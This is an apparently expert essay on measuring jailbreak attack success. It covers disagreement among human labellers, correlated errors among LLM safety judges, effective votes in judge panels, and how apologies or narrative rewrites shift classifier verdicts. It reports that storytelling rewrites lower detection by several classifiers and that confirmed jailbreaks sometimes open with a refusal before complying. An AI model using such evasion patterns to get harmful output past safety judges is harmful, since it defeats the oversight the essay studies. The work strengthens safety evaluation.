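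Two human labellers can agree on 95% of responses for different reasons. If they make independent errors at the same rate, each is wrong on about 2.6% of responses, and a majority of three such labellers is wrong on only about 0.2%. But if people agree perfectly on 90% of responses and split evenly on the other 10%, two labellers also agree 95% of the time. A majority vote doesn't help with those borderline responses, because the result depends on who was on the panel. In that case, even an ideal judge would match the majority label on only about 95% of responses, so a difference of one response between Llama 3 and GPT-4 means very little.

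Adding labellers makes the verdict more stable, but slowly. The benchmark *CASE-Bench*, whose item-by-item results the Stanford AIMS Lab hosts, uses about 21 crowd workers for each of its 900 items. If 60% of people would call a response harmful, the majority verdicts of two separate panels of three would differ 46% of the time, and those of two panels of 21 would still differ 29% of the time.

CASE-Bench also shows that a label can depend on information outside the text. It pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one context that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. It tests judgements of queries, not jailbreak responses, but the same problem arises in jailbreak evaluations, where a judge usually sees the request without context and has to guess who is asking.

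Even if labellers agree perfectly within each of two studies, the two groups could give opposite labels to the same response if their instructions differ. Souly and colleagues told labellers to look for factual errors, check claims with a search engine and deduct points for content that wouldn't work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, malicious code that doesn't run can still count as harmful, because the labels measure whether the model tried to comply.

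The cutoff for counting a response as harmful also affects the results. In the coin-flip data, each level of harm has fewer responses than the level below it, so at least a third of the 1,437 harmful responses must be at level 3. Counting only level 4 and above would reduce the harmful share from 22% to 14% or less. Taking the median has a similar effect in StrongREJECT's validation, where ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 become a score of 0, the same as if every rater had found no harm.

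A model's "true" success rate depends on how harm is defined and how people's opinions are combined. Suppose everyone would call 30% of a model's responses harmful, and 60% of people would call another 20% harmful. The majority vote of a very large panel gives a rate of 50%. Averaging each person's rate gives 42%, because the average person counts only 60% of the borderline responses as harmful. Two judges that report 42% and 50% could therefore both be accurate.

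The average person's rate is also cheaper to measure. One randomly chosen labeller per response gives an unbiased estimate of it, so a fixed budget gives a more precise estimate when spent on many responses with one label each than on a few responses with many labels. Checking whether a judge is right about a particular response is harder and justifies paying for the extra labellers.

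## Why judges can agree and both be wrong

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often treat agreement with a second judge as evidence that the first is accurate. Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the judges make mistakes independently. The human-labelled audits include requests on which four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

Suppose two judges each give the wrong yes/no verdict on 20% of responses. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of responses (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%. Each judge is 80% accurate in both cases, so the extra agreement comes entirely from shared mistakes.

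If each judge has an error rate of e, and both are wrong on a share w of responses, then

agreement = 1 − 2e + 2w

If the accuracy of two judges is fixed, they can agree more often only if w, the share of responses they both get wrong, also rises. Two judges that are each 80% accurate and agree on 90% of responses must both be wrong on 15% of all responses, which is a sixth of those they agree on.

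Two judges that always agree can have any error rate, but disagreement sets a minimum. When two yes/no verdicts differ, one of them is wrong, so two judges that disagree on 30% of responses have an average error rate of at least 15%.

### Tone and style

Judges can share errors because they react to the same superficial features. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models from five families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of responses to them. The judges picked the safer response in each pair or called a tie.

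In one test, judges compared a response with a copy that differed only by an added apology, so the right answer was a tie. The apologetic copy's win rate exceeded the original's by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 83 with GPT-4o and 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by at least 39 points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

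Comparing nearly identical texts probably exaggerates the effect, since the judge has few other differences to consider. A more realistic test compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by more than 2 points with eight judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate clearly fell only with Command R. Most of these judges would therefore make a model that apologises more look safer, and switching between them would seem to confirm the result.

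A judge's agreement with human labels didn't predict how well it would resist the effect of apologies. Apologies barely changed Command R Plus's verdicts, but it tied for the lowest agreement with human labels, at 62%, compared with 71% for the best judge. All of these models are now old, and jailbreak judges usually score one response at a time, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

Eiras and colleagues provide evidence from single responses. They took 100 of the *JailbreakBench* responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles while keeping the meaning. A person who labelled the rewritten versions gave at least 99% of them the original label. A list format made little difference, but a narrative style had large effects on some of the four safety classifiers:

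| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, narrative | Share flagged, original | Share flagged, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |

The last two columns follow from the published error rates. People would label about 50% of the responses harmful in both versions, but the share flagged by three of the four judges falls by 8 to 16 percentage points after the rewrite. A researcher comparing a model that writes plainly with one that tells stories could check the result with any two of those three judges and wrongly conclude that the storytelling model was safer. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 50 harmful responses, and WildGuard misses five more of them after the rewrite.

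### Correlated errors across models

Much larger studies show that language models' shared errors go beyond tone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

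The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to jailbreak judges. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are wrong about the same response always agree. But the result still makes it less plausible that models from different companies fail in unrelated ways.

The causes of shared errors differed between the leaderboards. On the one with 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On the one with 71 models, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So two highly capable models from different companies may not be very independent.

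Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of error overlap and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both teams used predictions from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, so their results are only partly independent.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Researchers who use several judges can express the loss of independence as a number of effective votes. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of their average error is [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k times that of one judge. With n independent judges it would be 1/n times as large, so setting the two equal gives

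effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

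Many of these items were ambiguous because Kohli deliberately included ones that people disagreed on. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to jailbreak evaluation. One of its datasets is PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains paired responses made for safety training. The judges had to pick the preferred response in 300 of these pairs.

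| Panel | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67% |
| All 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

Three independent judges, each 71% accurate, would reach about 80% accuracy by majority vote. The three frontier models from different companies reached 68%, although counting ties as errors may explain some of the shortfall. Two judges with these models' average accuracy and correlation would agree on about 84% of pairs, and both would be wrong on a quarter of those.

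These correlations depend on the labels being right. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models make many errors of their own. Wrong labels can matter more for the frontier models, which make fewer. On the RewardBench dataset, the three frontier models from different companies averaged 92% accuracy with a correlation of 0.56. Wrong labels on 5% of the items would produce about the same correlation even if the judges' real errors were completely independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is a lot but perhaps not impossible for preferences. Wrong labels may therefore partly explain the finding that better judges share more errors.

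### Self-preference

A judge can also share weaknesses with the model it grades. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models' answers as an answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. The effect was stronger for models with the same developer or architecture as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

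A judge may give its own family high scores because the family writes better responses, so high scores alone don't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgements of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality and finds that GPT and Claude judges favour other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges don't.

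The evidence from safety benchmarks is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, compares the failure rates that individual judges assign to each model and finds no strong sign of self-preference. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental health conversations, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to re-score verdicts from GPT-4o mini. The judges agree on 60% of responses from GPT-3.5 and 62% from Gemini 2.5, which the paper treats as evidence against self-preference. But agreement is the wrong statistic for this, because if each judge were lenient towards its own model family, the judges would disagree about both families and the two agreement rates could still be similar.

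A better test compares the direction of the disagreements. Suppose a GPT judge gives a GPT model an ASR of 10% and a Claude model 16%, while a Claude judge gives them 14% and 12%. Each judge gives the model from its own family an ASR 4 points lower than the other judge does. This pattern is a warning sign of bias, but it can't show which judge is biased or whether both are.

A judge's preference for its own model family's writing could bias jailbreak scores in either direction. The judge might excuse the family's harmful responses. But under a rubric like StrongREJECT, which gives higher harmfulness scores to specific and convincing answers, the same preference could make the family look less safe.

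### What a four-of-five rule can remove

Panels are most useful against mistakes that only one judge makes. Suppose five judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent. If an attack counts as successful only when at least four judges flag the response, the false positive rate falls to about 0.05%.

Now suppose that 3% of harmless responses fool all five judges, and that the judges' other errors are independent. Each judge's false positive rate is still 10%, but the panel's is now about 3%, roughly 65 times as high as before. Requiring a unanimous vote would barely lower it. If each judge independently catches 80% of harmful responses, the panel catches 74%. For a model with a true jailbreak success rate of 2%, the panel would report about 4.4%, and two thirds of the jailbreaks it confirmed would be false.

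Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a four-of-five rule. This is the red-team study whose five judges flagged between 20% and 66.5% of the same attempts. None of the judges comes from Anthropic, which made all three target models, so no judge graded its own family. Franco also reports the ASR under every other voting rule, over 15,652 attempts per model:

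| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the safest under every rule, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one unusual judge. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the least safe depends on the rule, as Franco acknowledges. Requiring five votes instead of four cuts the rates by more than half for two of the models and by half for the third. Most of that drop is probably due to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the judge that flagged only 20%.

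Franco notes that the ratio of Fable 5.1's ASR to Fable 5's rises from 2.2 to 5 as the rule gets stricter, and takes this as a sign of real harm instead of judge noise. The rise does make random noise an unlikely explanation, but harmless responses that most of the panel wrongly marks as harmful would also count under the stricter rules. If Fable 5.1 writes more of those, the ratio would grow in the same way.

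Under the four-of-five rule, a false positive requires four judges to be wrong, but two judges that miss the same kind of harm are enough to reject a real jailbreak. Since Gemini rejects 80% of the attempts, one more judge's miss will often be enough.

Franco read a random sample of unanimously confirmed responses from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. These openings hadn't misled the judges, but a response whose opening misled even one judge wouldn't have been in the sample. Franco did no large-scale human audit, so the share of jailbreaks that the panel missed is unknown.

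More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't help much. The established methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, apart from one method that was too unstable to rely on. Choosing judges with opposite biases is more promising. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a jury from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite biases about response order. It was less sensitive to superficial features than their two larger juries, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. In the realistic test, all three members had shifted slightly towards apologetic responses, so their biases couldn't cancel out. The researchers also chose and tested the jury on the same data, which probably makes its results look better than they should.

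### Choosing a second judge

A useful second judge contradicts the first when the first is wrong and agrees with it otherwise. If the first judge errs on a share e₁ of responses and both judges err on a share w, the second reveals

1 − w/e₁

of the first judge's errors. Independence helps by keeping w small, but the second judge also has to be accurate. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report for RewardBench show the trade-off when the first judge is a frontier model with an accuracy of 89%:

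| Second judge | Accuracy | Error correlation with first | First judge's errors revealed | Total disagreement | Disagreements where the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 89% | 0.44 | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| A small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 57% | 35% | 18% |

The small model's errors are almost unrelated to the first judge's. Even so, it reveals only slightly more of the first judge's errors, and when the two disagree, the small model is wrong more than four fifths of the time. It would be useful for adding votes to a panel or finding cases for human review, but it would be a poor replacement for the first judge.

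Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible minimum, mainly to avoid self-preference, but on its own it does little to make judges' errors less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

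Shared training is probably a better sign that two judges will make the same mistakes than a shared developer is, but developers rarely disclose enough to check it, though the base model is sometimes public. For example, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 are both built on Meta's Llama models, so using one to check the other is less reassuring than you might expect from their different names.

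Judges that work differently can still reach the same wrong conclusion from the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning. They compared it with three small commercial language models on essays, chatbot replies and similar material. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Unclear labels, or human conventions that the rubrics left out, may explain part of this. A judge that uses other evidence, such as a reference answer or an expert's knowledge of the subject, has a better chance of catching such mistakes.

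A new rubric is the easiest change to make and probably the least effective. Rewording the prompt left Kohli's panel at 2.2 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as unsafe. This is compatible with Zhang's experiment, where rewording a prompt tripled the average harmful rate, because a prompt can make a judge much stricter without helping it tell harmful responses from harmless ones. It also matters whether both rubrics contain the same gap, as in the earlier example where two judges flagged harmless discussions and both ranked the safer model as more dangerous.

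None of these differences guarantees independence, so it's better to measure w on responses with human labels. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of them. If a jailbreak judge is wrong on 10% of 200 responses, there are only 20 errors, and an estimate that the second judge reveals half of them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Researchers will usually need more than 200 labels to choose between two candidate judges, although they can use the same labels to test every candidate.
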